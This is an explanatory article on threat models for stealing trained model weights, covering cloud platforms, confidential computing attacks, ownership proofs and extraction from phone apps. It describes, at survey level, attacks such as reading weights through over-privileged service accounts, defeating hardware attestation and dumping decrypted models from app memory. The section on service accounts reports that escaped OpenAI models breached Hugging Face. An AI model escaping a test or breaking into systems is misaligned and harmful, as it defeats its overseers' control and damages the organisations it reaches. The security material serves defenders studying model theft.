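# Threat models for the theft of trained models: access to weights through cloud platforms and software libraries

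## Trained models, access to them and claims of ownership

Model theft is the copying or use of a trained machine-learning model without its owner's permission. Training a leading language model can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, but the trained model is a set of files that anyone with read access can easily copy. The copy behaves exactly like the original and may reappear under another name, so an owner who suspects a rival of theft has to show where the rival's model came from. *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than 190 works on such proofs and dates the earliest to 2017. Each proof rests on assumptions about what the thief could read and what the owner can later inspect, and it can fail under different assumptions.

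### What a thief copies

A very small model might estimate the price of a house as *w*₁ × floor area + *w*₂ × number of rooms + *b*. The formula is the model's *architecture*, the arrangement of operations (in larger models, layers of operations) that an input passes through. The three numbers *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* are its *weights*, also called parameters. The *training data* are the records of past sales used to calculate the weights, and the *training code* is the program that calculated them. Once the weights exist, pricing a house requires only the formula and the weights, not the sales records.

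Neural networks differ from this mainly in scale. Sun and colleagues write a network as *y* = φ(*x*; θ), where *x* is the input, θ the weights and φ the architecture. Training searches for the θ that minimizes the error L(φ(*X*; θ), *Y*), where *X* and *Y* are the inputs and correct outputs in the training data. Only training uses these data, so a copy of the weights and architecture is enough to run the model.

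In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the policy research organisation RAND names only two things that a thief with the weights of a large language model still needs. One is the computing power to run it, which RAND put at under $0.005 per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The other is the architecture, a small amount of information that many engineers have to know and that a thief might infer from the structure of the weights. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models are now old, but the figures still show how much less it costs to run a stolen model than to train one. At RAND's rate, $78 million would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output from a stolen copy of GPT-4.

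Copying a model's weights does not give a thief the training data or training code. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), contrasts weights, which an owner can secure on a few servers, with know-how, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and employees' memories. However, a person who can read the weights can work out some of the methods behind them. RAND points out that developers often scrape training data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, so a thief may be able to gather a good part of it without entering the owner's network.

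RAND counts one and perhaps two cases in which a leading model's weights leaked irretrievably, citing a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in the 2024 leak, an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and it turned out to be an internal model that its owner had shared privately under early access.

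The *owner* trained the model or holds the rights to it, and the owner's original is the *source model*. A *holder* is anyone able to read the weights, lawfully or not, and a *thief* is a holder who uses the model or passes it on without permission. The *suspect model* is the one alleged to come from the source model, and the *verifier*, who may be the owner, a court or a hired expert, tests whether it does. The suspect model may be a *derived model*, which someone made by changing the source model's weights, or an *independent model*, whose makers never used the source model.

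### Describing the attacker

Security researchers test a defence against a *threat model*, a description of what the attacker wants and can do. For model theft, this covers the attacker's goal, access, knowledge and resources. The US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) includes limits on the attacker's queries, computing power and time.

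The attacker's goal is usually commercial. *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (Lederer, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) gives two common motives. The attacker either lacks the data, skill, time or computing power to train a model, or does not want to accept the licence terms or pay the fees. An attacker who expects the owner to investigate also wants to prevent the owner from proving ownership. In the threat model of Nasery and colleagues, the attacker runs the owner's model as a public service and wants to keep its answers useful while making the owner's test fail.

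There are two main kinds of access to a model. *White-box access* is the ability to read its weights and architecture. *Query access*, also called black-box access, is the ability only to send inputs and see outputs. Sun and colleagues divide access into finer levels. At level 0, the attacker has full access to several models trained on similar data. At level 1, the attacker has full access to the protected model alone. At the levels between 1 and 4, the attacker sees some of the model's internal signals or the probability it gives to each label. At level 4, the attacker sees only the label that the model picked for each input.

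The attacker's knowledge beyond this matters just as much, especially knowledge of how the owner proves ownership. Nasery and colleagues assume that the method is public and only its random choices are secret, so the attacker can run the same procedure but cannot tell which test inputs it gave the owner. Sun and colleagues observe, however, that current schemes still depend on keeping the algorithm secret. They class an attacker who has learned the algorithm, for instance by bribing an insider, among the strongest.

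An attacker's resources include money and machines, but data often determines what the attacker can do. In Sun and colleagues' grading, an attacker with plenty of suitable labelled data could train a good model unaided and may steal only to save computation. An attacker with similar but unlabelled data needs the owner's model to label it. An attacker with too little data for either approach can only modify a copy of the weights. *Surrogate data*, meaning data similar to the training data but not taken from it, can partly make up for the shortage.

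In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers through queries and found that only a small fraction explicitly defined a threat model. Some of those that did reported experiments run under different conditions. For most of the papers, the reviewers had to infer the threat model from the experimental set-up. They concluded that only a small share of the attacks can be compared with one another.

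### Data, model or queries

Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021), in *Dataset Inference*, group attackers by what they have obtained: the training data, the model, or only answers to queries. An attacker with the data can use it to train a new model from scratch or an imitation of the owner's model. An attacker with the model can *fine-tune* it (train it a little further on other data) and present the result as new work. An attacker with query access collects the model's predictions on a large number of inputs and trains another model to reproduce them. The literature calls all three kinds of attacker thieves, although only an attacker with the model can read its weights. Maini and colleagues' own method aims to detect all three kinds of theft by checking a suspect model for traces of the owner's training data.

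The attacker who holds the model has, in their words, "complete access to the victim model, but not the dataset". They say this can happen when an insider takes the model, or when an owner publishes it for academic purposes under a licence that forbids commercial use and someone commercialises it anyway. Lederer and colleagues call the second case a "legal copy" because the holder had every right to the files, and the wrong lies in redistributing them, for instance through a paid service.

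Neither route guarantees that the thief lacks the data. An academic model may have been trained on a public benchmark that anyone can download, and an employee who can copy the weights may also be able to read the training set. The assumption that the thief has full access to the model but none to its data should therefore be checked in each case. NIST reserves "white-box" for attackers who also know the training data, and uses "gray-box" for those who know the model and its parameters but not the data. Here, however, "white-box" means access to the weights and architecture, whether or not the attacker also has the data.

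How a thief reaches the weights depends partly on where the model runs. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) distinguishes cloud services from client-side software, such as a phone app or the software on an Amazon Echo speaker. Client-side software may put the weights on the customer's device, where whoever controls the device can try to extract them. A cloud service keeps the weights on servers and gives customers only query access, but some people other than customers can read what is on the servers. The paper lists malware, insiders and attacks through the query interface as ways to steal the model. The thief may then compress the model to fit a smaller device and release it as their own service or product.

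### Whose access to which model

Proving theft depends on the verifier's access to the suspect model, which is not determined by the thief's access to the source model. Lederer and colleagues note that the burden of proof generally lies with the rights holder. Oliynyk and colleagues overstate the owner's difficulty when they write that, because the law protects models as trade secrets, an owner has no legal means of protecting a model once it leaks. Trade-secret law does allow claims against a person who took the secret, but such a claim still needs evidence that the suspect model is the owner's. The evidence the owner can collect depends on which column of this table the case falls in.

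| | Verifier can read the suspect model's weights | Verifier can only query the suspect model |
|---|---|---|
| **Thief could read the source model's weights** | An anonymous user posts miqu-1-70b for anyone to download (Nasery and colleagues) | A company runs the owner's model on its own servers without permission and offers the public only query access to it (Nasery and colleagues) |
| **Thief could only query the source model** | A company trains an imitation from a service's answers, and a court has both sides hand over their models (Maini and colleagues) | A customer of a pay-per-query service trains an imitation and sells it through another such service (Lederer and colleagues) |

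The white-box tests in the left-hand column provide better evidence. According to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), they are reliable because a model's weights are stable, while tests that rely on its outputs are less dependable because the outputs vary from one run to the next. But a suspect who has not published the weights will rarely hand them over voluntarily. Sun and colleagues expect that the verifier will usually need an agency that can compel disclosure, and Maini and colleagues imagine a neutral arbitrator to whom both parties give access.

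In the right-hand column, the suspect also runs the machine where the test takes place. A thief who holds the weights can study them offline for as long as they like, then filter the verifier's questions or alter the answers. Both Nasery and colleagues and Cao and colleagues assume a white-box thief and a verifier limited to queries. Cao and colleagues chose this setup partly because a test that needs only queries works on both cloud services and client-side software. Such a test also works on openly released models. Nasery and colleagues recount that in 2024 critics used queries to expose one of these, Llama3-V, as an uncredited derivative of the open model MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, and its makers withdrew it.

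Papers use "white-box" for more than one of these situations. Lederer and colleagues use it for the owner's access to the attacker's model. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) does too, and extends it to the model's internal signals and gradients (which show how the output would shift if the weights changed). Sun and colleagues use the term for both attackers and verification in the same survey. They define white-box verification once by access to the suspect model and once, in a caption, by knowledge of the original.

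### Watermarks and fingerprints

A *watermark* is a secret mark that the owner puts into a model before release, either in its weights or in its answers to a *trigger set*, a batch of secret inputs whose answers the owner chose in advance. The verifier looks for the same mark in the suspect model.

A *fingerprint* is an identifying property that a model already has, such as the exact place where a classifier's output changes from one label to another. The verifier measures that property in both models and compares the results.

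Cao and colleagues distinguish watermarking, which embeds a mark in a model, from fingerprinting, which extracts a fingerprint from the existing model. An owner who discovers a theft can therefore still fingerprint the source model, but a watermark helps only if it was embedded before the thief copied the model. Fingerprinting also leaves the model's accuracy unchanged, while embedding a watermark can lower it.

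Researchers use the terms "watermark" and "fingerprint" inconsistently. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) treats model watermarks as a kind of fingerprint, and Nasery and colleagues call marks trained into the weights "invasive fingerprints". Lederer and colleagues use "fingerprint" for an added mark that differs for each recipient, so that the owner can tell whose copy leaked.

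### Copying through queries

An attacker can also imitate a model without reading its weights, by sending it many inputs, recording the outputs and training a *substitute model* on the pairs. Oliynyk and colleagues measure the substitute's accuracy, the share of test inputs it gets right, and its fidelity, the share on which it agrees with the original, including its mistakes. According to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the attacker needs neither the parameters nor the training data, and an attacker with no suitable inputs can generate artificial ones and refine them using the model's outputs.

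The technique is a form of *distillation*, which developers also use for ordinary purposes. Oliynyk and colleagues describe distillation as a way of compressing a large "teacher" model into a smaller "student", commonly with white-box access to the teacher and with the original training data available. Model stealing uses the variants in which the student learns only from a finished teacher's outputs. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models in this way, through query interfaces, cloud providers and resellers. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral practice, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

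Proving that a model was distilled from another is a different problem from proving that its weights were copied. The person training a substitute starts from fresh weights and can choose another architecture, so a mark in the source model's weights does not carry over directly. Sun and colleagues find such marks generally vulnerable to this kind of copying. Some attacks do not fit neatly into either category. An attacker with no direct access to the files can sometimes recover the architecture or even the weights by measuring a machine's timing, power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. Oliynyk and colleagues leave these side-channel attacks out of their comparison because they demand such different capabilities. A thief who already has the weights may also choose to distil the model. Maini and colleagues tested a thief who trained a new model to imitate the stolen one on purely synthetic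 inputs. This requires another round of training, but the new model's weights need not resemble the owner's at all.

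## Who can read a model's weights in a cloud service

A model that runs on a cloud service exists in several copies. Its weights pass through storage, a catalogue, a software package and the memory of the chips that run it, and different people and programs can read them at each step. *ModeLeak*, a 2024 investigation by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, documents much of this path on Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and running models. Suppose a bank has trained a model there to detect fraudulent payments.

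### From storage to endpoint

The finished weights go into a *storage bucket*, which works like an online folder. Any of the bank's staff whose role includes read permission can copy them, and so can any program that runs under a *service account* (an identity the platform gives to software instead of a person) with that permission. Google, the platform operator, runs the underlying machines. RAND advises owners to encrypt stored weights, restrict access by role and isolate the storage from outside networks. Encryption protects against someone who steals a disk, but not against an operator who also keeps the key. RAND also recommends regular backups, which need the same protection as the original weights.

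A *model registry* lists the bank's models and their versions, and staff deploy a model from there. On Vertex AI, the registry can also export a model's files to a bucket. When Palo Alto Networks exported a model, the files included the weights, the model's saved structure and the name of the software image that runs it. So in practice, anyone with permission to export a model has white-box access to it.

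The platform deploys the model using a *container image*, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run. Vertex AI automatically uploads the image to a repository in a separate project used for deployment, and a cluster of machines starts containers from the image. The bank's staff rarely need to enter this second project, but the platform's service accounts access it constantly.

The running container loads the weights into the memory of an *accelerator*, usually a graphics processor (GPU), which does the model's arithmetic. The weights must be there in usable form because the GPU needs them for every input. The operator controls the rest of the computer and the building it is in. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's GPUs, cites earlier experiments in which researchers reconstructed models by monitoring the traffic between the memory, the processor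 and the GPU.

Several customers, or *tenants*, may share one physical machine. The operator's software should keep each tenant out of the others' memory, but this isolation has sometimes failed. The Hacker News (2025) reported on L1TF Reloaded, a memory-reading flaw. Google fixed it, and Amazon said it did not affect guests on its Nitro servers. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* also lists isolation problems in a feature that divides one Nvidia GPU among several users. Small models on shared chips are more exposed to such flaws than the largest models, which fill many GPUs by themselves. RAND puts the weights of GPT-4, for example, in the terabytes.

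The path ends at the *endpoint*, the network address to which the bank's own applications, or its customers, send inputs. These applications and customers have only query access. Most of the owner's staff could work under a similar restriction. RAND observes that most uses of a model do not require free read access to all its weights, so an owner can give employees an interface that runs the model but makes the weights hard to copy. A large model's size also helps prevent theft, because it is hard to move terabytes of data out of a network unnoticed.

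### Training services and serving services

The operator can read the bank's training data as well as the model's weights, because the bank trained the model on the operator's machines. If the bank had trained the model in its own building and uploaded only the result, the operator would have the weights but might never see the payment records. Zhang, He and Lee (2018) base their threat model on this difference in *Privacy-preserving Machine Learning through Data Obfuscation*.

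In a *training service*, the customer uploads the data and chooses a learning algorithm, and the operator's machines produce the model. A dishonest operator has direct access to the whole training set. If the customer also uses the operator's training code, the operator knows the data, the code, the architecture and the weights.

In a *serving service*, the customer uploads a finished model and the operator runs it for remote users. Zhang and colleagues assume that the operator has white-box access to the model and its *hyperparameters*, settings such as the number of training passes over the data. If the customer trained the model elsewhere, the operator may have none of the training data. Remote users have only query access.

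The assumption that a thief has the weights but not the training data fits the operator of a model-serving platform, provided the owner trained the model elsewhere and does not keep the data on the same platform. This condition often needs checking, because one company may sell both training and serving, and a customer may use both. Some ownership tests depend on the condition because they assume that only the real owner has the training data.

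When a company fine-tunes someone else's model with its own records on a cloud operator's machines, the operator sees those records but not necessarily the much larger data set used to train the original model. An owner who wants to use secret data to prove theft therefore has to specify which of the two sets is secret.

Several organisations can also train one model together. Zhang and colleagues describe an arrangement in which participants constantly exchange weights but keep their own data. Each participant can therefore read the weights but has only a share of the training data.

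Someone who has a model's weights but not its training data can still learn something about that data. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Ateniese and colleagues, who used weights to infer properties of training data, including the nationalities of the speakers in a speech recogniser's training set. Revealing such information can seriously breach privacy, but a thief would need far more to train the model again. Zhang and colleagues also cite a more direct leak, designed by Song and colleagues, in which a malicious training provider hides training records in the weights and an accomplice who later reads the weights can recover the records.

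Zhang and colleagues propose that customers disguise their data before uploading it, either by adding random noise to sensitive records or by adding invented records to hide the statistics of a group. In their experiments, this defeated four existing privacy attacks and reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%. The method does little against model theft, because the training provider still produces the weights and holds a data set good enough to train an accurate model.

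### What Bedrock and AWS Marketplace promise

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers two arrangements that restrict who can reach a model, and they restrict different people.

Amazon Bedrock sells access to models from many developers. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the Bedrock team owns and operates a separate "Model Deployment Account" for each developer in every region where the service runs. After a developer delivers its model, AWS makes a deep copy of the developer's inference and training software in those accounts. The developer cannot access the accounts, which protects Bedrock's customers by preventing the developer from reading their prompts, the model's answers or the service's logs.

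Under the same rule, the developer cannot inspect the places where copies of its model run. If it suspected that someone had copied the weights from a deployment account, it would need AWS's logs and cooperation to find out. AWS receives the model and the software around it, but the arrangement does not require the developer to hand over its original training data. AWS is therefore in the position of the serving operator in Zhang and colleagues' threat model.

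AWS has since limited what its own employees can do. According to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*, all Bedrock models now run on an engine named Mantle, whose "zero operator access" design removes "any technical means for AWS operators to access customer data". This promise is about customers' data, so a developer worried about theft would want the same assurance for its weights, and evidence that AWS keeps to it.

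AWS Marketplace lets a seller offer a model that runs in the buyer's AWS account. According to AWS's *Security and intellectual property with Amazon SageMaker AI*, the seller packages the product in container images, which AWS encrypts in storage and in transit and scans for vulnerabilities. Buyers can use the product only through AWS's endpoints. They cannot download the images or model files, or access the underlying machines. The seller cannot see the buyer's data, and the product has no network connection through which it could send data out.

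Although the model runs in the buyer's account, the buyer can only query it. The seller has to trust AWS to enforce this restriction and not to read the model files itself.

The boundary is weaker for sellers of a training algorithm. The buyer runs the algorithm on their own data, and the resulting model files are saved in the buyer's account. A seller who wants to hide anything in those files has to encrypt them. Since the product cannot fetch a key over the network, AWS tells sellers to put the keys inside the container image, so the encryption protects the seller only while the buyer cannot open the image. A buyer who opened it would have both the weights and all the training data, so a proof of ownership based on secret training data would be useless against that buyer.

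### Cloud employees as insiders

A public dispute arose in November 2025 over how many people at a cloud company can reach a customer's weights. It concerned Anthropic, whose Claude models run on machines at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic had committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy to protect the weights of its more capable models against several groups of attackers, including corporate espionage teams.

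In the post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic's security standard had to cover attacks by espionage teams at the cloud companies. With a senior executive's backing, such a team would have almost unlimited physical access to machines that hold Claude's weights. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the company applies its protections to cloud deployments as well. He later pointed to a May 2025 change in which Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats the standard covers. The policy defines these as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

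The disagreement was over whether an Amazon or Google employee counts as an "insider". Habryka thought the word meant Anthropic's own staff, which would exclude 50 to 100 people. If it also covered the cloud companies, Habryka estimated that it would exclude 2,000 to 3,000. A second Anthropic employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Habryka answered that authorisation was irrelevant because the danger came from people who could physically reach the machines or log into them.

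Habryka is right that a threat model of theft should cover more people than those authorised to read the weights. But the Anthropic employee also argued that people who can log into a machine without permission to read the weights would find it hard to get them out, and copying terabytes off a server unnoticed is indeed much harder than getting near it. Habryka did not expect a theft either, and estimated about a 6% chance that one of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. A cloud employee who succeeded would have white-box access to the model but probably none of Anthropic's training data.

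### What a service account can read

Software in a cloud service has its own permissions, and any code that runs under a service account can use all of that account's permissions. Both flaws that Palo Alto Networks found in Vertex AI came from accounts that could read more than they needed. Google has fixed both flaws, but in 2026 researchers found another in Vertex AI's software development kit.

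One flaw was in *custom jobs*, programs that customers write to train or tune a model. By default, a custom job ran under a service account that could read, change and delete every storage bucket in the customer's project. The account could also read every table in BigQuery, Google's database service. An employee with permission to create custom jobs, and no other permission, could therefore reach data the company had not meant to show them. A company may well keep its training data in the same buckets and tables, so a thief could have used this flaw to take the data as well as models.

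The other flaw concerned deployed models. A model file can come with its own container image, which can contain any program. The researchers deployed a malicious model in a test project and found that its code ran under the service account that handles predictions. This account couldn't change anything, but it could read every model deployed in the project, including those from other teams, so the researchers were able to copy them all.

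They also copied the *adapters* of fine-tuned language models. An adapter is a set of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to an existing model. Google had disabled the registry's export function for these models, but the prediction account could read the storage buckets that held the adapter files. An adapter does not work without the existing model, but it contains everything the customer's fine-tuning added.

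According to Palo Alto Networks, an outsider could have used this second flaw by publishing a malicious model in a public repository and waiting for an employee of the target company to deploy it. The outsider would then have had white-box access to the company's deployed models but not to the data behind them. Palo Alto Networks advises companies to let very few people deploy models in projects that contain valuable ones, and to test new models in a separate environment.

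Intruders can also get data and credentials from a model platform. In July 2026, intruders reached a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several service credentials, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The intruders were OpenAI models that had escaped from an internal test, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

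### Keeping the operator out

*Confidential computing* is a set of hardware features designed to keep a cloud operator from seeing inside a machine while a customer uses it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how it works on current chips. The processor sets up a *trusted execution environment*, in this case a protected virtual machine, and encrypts its memory with keys that the operator's software never holds. Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends the protected area to the GPU and encrypts the connection between the GPU and the processor.

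The customer also needs to verify that the remote machine works this way, through a process called *remote attestation*. The hardware measures the software it loads at start-up and signs the result with a key that the customer can trace to the chip's manufacturer.

Together, these features allow an owner to run a model in the cloud without giving the operator readable weights:

1. The owner encrypts the weights and uploads the encrypted file.
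2. A protected machine starts up and sends its attestation to a key server that the owner trusts.
3. The key server checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of the approved software.
4. If they match, the key server sends the machine the decryption key, and the machine decrypts the weights inside the protected area.

*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a proposal from the company OPAQUE that would tie the use of weights to hardware on an approved list. The public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of attestations from real chips.

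If all this works, the operator stores and runs a model that it cannot read. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) has this goal for data sets as well as models. An owner could then train a model on rented machines without showing the operator the data or the weights, which would remove the difference between training and serving services. But the owner has to trust Intel's and Nvidia's hardware and the Intel service that checks attestations.

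Confidential mode slows models only modestly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, gives a slowdown of under 7% for a language model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. Limited availability is a bigger obstacle. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that only Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud offered Nvidia's H100 GPUs in confidential mode. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that many rented GPUs, especially consumer and workstation models from online marketplaces, have no hardware attestation.

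### Attacks on confidential computing

Even in confidential mode, the weights may be unencrypted in the GPU's own memory. According to *CloakLM* (2026), Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs control which programs can read this memory but do not encrypt it, because decrypting the weights at every use would slow the chip too much. *Confidential LLM Inference* agrees about the H100, a Hopper chip, but reports that the B100, a Blackwell chip, does encrypt its memory. The paper could not test this because no cloud company yet offered the B100 in confidential mode. A model's owner cannot safely assume that Blackwell memory is encrypted until Nvidia or an independent test confirms it.

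Attacks on the main processor's memory have gone further. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an *interposer*, a small device that sits between the processor and a memory module and records the traffic. It was built from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, where earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000.

The recorded traffic was encrypted, but Intel's and AMD's server chips encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produce the same encrypted text. When a processor signs a message, its secret key determines which table entries it looks up. Chuang and colleagues recorded the encrypted table, watched which entries the processor fetched, and worked out the key piece by piece.

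In this way they extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine, which let them sign false attestations for any computer. They also used an attestation borrowed from another machine to pass Nvidia's attestation check while running programs on a GPU with no protection. An owner's key server that relied on these checks would send the decryption key to an unprotected machine, and the attacker could then read the weights without breaking any encryption.

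A second attack, DDRop, became public in September 2026. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the attack's interposer costs under $200. While TEE.fail only observes memory traffic, DDRop blocks chosen writes to memory, so the processor later reads an old value as if it were current. The encryption does not reveal this because the old value still decrypts correctly.

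DDRop shows that the method can read another virtual machine's private memory on Intel's TDX, though it demonstrates this only in TDX's default mode. It also shows that an attacker can replace the measurement a machine presents for attestation, so that a machine under the attacker's control passes as trusted. The attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access to the server.

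A remote intruder rarely has both, but a cloud operator always does. The chip makers do not claim to protect against this kind of attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fix for TEE.fail because AMD considers physical attacks out of scope, and Intel (2025) takes the same position. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* attributes the weakness to manufacturers giving up resistance to physical attacks to keep performance overhead low. Recent research designs also exclude physical attacks. For example, *PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting facts about large models, assumes an attacker who controls the host machine but does not tamper with the hardware.

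Confidential computing is still useful because it shuts out administrators who work through software and intruders who have taken over the operator's systems. An operator who wanted the weights would have to send someone into the data centre with a device, which takes planning and leaves witnesses. But the owner of the weights still depends on the operator's honesty and its control of the building, and Chuang and colleagues conclude that customers "must ensure they trust their cloud".

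As one remedy, Chuang and colleagues discuss checking where a machine is, or accepting only particular processors known to be in secure buildings. Attestation alone does not provide either check. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into encrypted connections that rely on attestation. An attacker can divert such a connection, so that the client verifies a genuine server but encrypts its data for a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of binding the attestation to the connection, and none stopped the attack. An attacker could steal a decryption key for a model's weights in the same way.

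Ordinary software faults remain a risk. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) discusses two breaches at companies that run models inside trusted execution environments. One company had left a server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At the other, an attacker exploited a flaw in the model-serving software inside the protected area. These services exist mainly to keep customers' prompts private, but software inside the protected area also has to read the weights, and the hardware does not block that access when an attacker controls the software.

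### What each party can read

The table assumes that the owner has not published the model. Palo Alto Networks, Chuang and colleagues, The Hacker News and Miller describe the kinds of flaws and attacks that the table mentions.

| Party | Weights | Architecture | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of a training service | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Operator of a serving service, such as AWS with Bedrock | Yes, subject to its own internal controls | Yes | Only if the owner also keeps the data on the platform |
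| Operator of a confidential computing service | Only through a physical attack or a flaw in the protected software | Same as for the weights | Same as for the weights if the owner trains there; otherwise no |
| Owner's staff | Those whose role allows it | Many engineers | Those whose role allows it |
| Service account | Every model that its permissions cover | Usually, as it is stored with the weights | Only if its permissions cover the place where the owner keeps the data |
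| AWS Marketplace buyer of a finished model | No | No | No |
| AWS Marketplace buyer of a training algorithm | Yes, unless the seller encrypts the model files | Often, if the files are not encrypted | Yes, because the buyer supplies it |
| Other tenants | Only if isolation fails | Only if isolation fails | Only if isolation fails during training |
| Intruder | Whatever the captured account or machine can read | Usually, along with the weights | Only if the captured account or machine can read it |
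| User of the endpoint | No | No | No |

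## How software libraries and installed programs expose weights

Owners often publish models for other developers to download, or build them into programs that customers install. Either way, the recipient can usually read the weights, whatever the licence allows. Weights or training data can also leak through the software that developers use to train, upload and serve models.

### Published and licensed weights

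A *model hub* is a public site, such as Hugging Face or Google's TensorFlow Hub, where developers share trained models. A software library can download a model with a line or two of code and save it on the user's disk. The files include the weights and the architecture because the user's machine will run the model. A user who accepts the licence therefore has white-box access to what Lederer and colleagues call a legal copy, and commits theft only by breaking the licence terms.

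The owner in such a case cannot cite a break-in, so they have to show that the suspect's product contains the model and that the licence does not allow this use. The training data do not come with the weights, but the user may have the data anyway if the owner used a public collection.

Many products contain a model that began on a hub. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways for an app developer to get a model: training one from scratch, fine-tuning a public one, or using a public one unchanged. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on models in phone apps, describes an experiment on 53 Android apps with fine-tuned models. For 38 of them, attackers worked out which public model the app had started from and used it to design inputs that fooled the app. Two rivals' models may resemble each other because both companies lawfully started from the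 same public model, and an owner should rule this out before alleging theft.

Other owners sell their models in software development kits (SDKs). Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, studied companies such as SenseTime and Face++, which sell SDKs for tasks like face recognition. An app developer builds the kit into a product and is supposed to use the model only by sending it inputs. But the kit includes the model files, so the developer has a copy of the weights, usually encrypted.

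A licence for offline use cost $50,000 to $200,000 a year and covered any number of devices, so the seller could not count the devices or easily notice unlicensed ones. An online licence cost $10,000 for up to 10,000 devices, each of which had to register with the seller. App developers usually shipped the licence file unprotected inside the app, where a thief could copy it. The researchers found 60 cases in which different companies' apps used the same licence, including one licence shared by 12 companies. They considered this a sign of illegal use, though related companies may sometimes share a licence lawfully. A thief who copies both the kit and the licence gets a working model but none of the seller's training data.

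### How an app stores and loads a model

An app that runs a model on the phone itself needs the weights there. The developer trains the model on a server, converts it to a format for phones and usually packs it into the app's installation file. Google's TensorFlow Lite uses .tflite files, and Apple's Core ML uses .mlmodel files. According to Huang and colleagues' 2026 survey, these files contain the weights, the architecture and a description of the inputs and outputs, and often extras such as a list of labels. Many developers also *quantize* the model, storing each weight less precisely to save space.

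Anyone can download an Android app, unpack it with a free tool and search it for model files. The models that Sun and colleagues extracted in their study of apps ranged from 160 kilobytes to 20 megabytes. Models this small lack the protection of a leading language model, whose size makes it hard to steal from a data centre.

Some developers encrypt the model file, but the app has to decrypt it before use, so the decrypted weights are in memory while the model runs. An attacker would have to break into a cloud server to read that memory, but a phone's owner can read it with an *instrumentation* tool, which inserts code into a running program.

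The researchers behind *Mind Your Weight(s)* built such an attack, called ModelXtractor. It uses the normal sequence of events in an app:

1. The app checks its licence and obtains the decryption key.
2. It decrypts the model into a *buffer*, a reserved stretch of memory.
3. The machine-learning library loads the model from the buffer.
4. The app releases the buffer for other uses, and ModelXtractor copies the contents just before this happens.

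The attacker doesn't need to have the key or even know the encryption method. ModelXtractor recognises a model by typical layer names, such as "conv1", or by the buffer's size, which usually matches the encrypted file's. Copying buffers as they were freed captured 12 of the 15 models that the researchers list. They got the other three by copying at a different moment or by saving more of the app's memory.

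One lending app encrypted each model, bundled the models into an archive and encrypted the archive too, but ModelXtractor still found the readable models in memory. The developer of a malware detector instead encrypted the list of features that the model takes as input, so that a thief would not know what inputs to give it, but the researchers copied the list as the app decrypted it.

### How many apps leave their models readable

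*Mind Your Weight(s)* covered popular and recent apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. It excluded compressed files, then counted a model file as encrypted if its bytes looked almost perfectly random. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) repeated the test in *SoK* on Android apps released from 2020 to 2023. The newest count, in *THEMIS*, covers only Google Play apps with TensorFlow Lite models. Each research team also tried to recover encrypted models from memory.

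| Study | Apps | Models readable in the app's files | Encrypted models recovered from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues (2020) | 46,753, of which 1,468 used machine learning on the device | All models in 602 of the 1,468 apps (41%) | From 18 of the 29 apps that the researchers could get to run a model |
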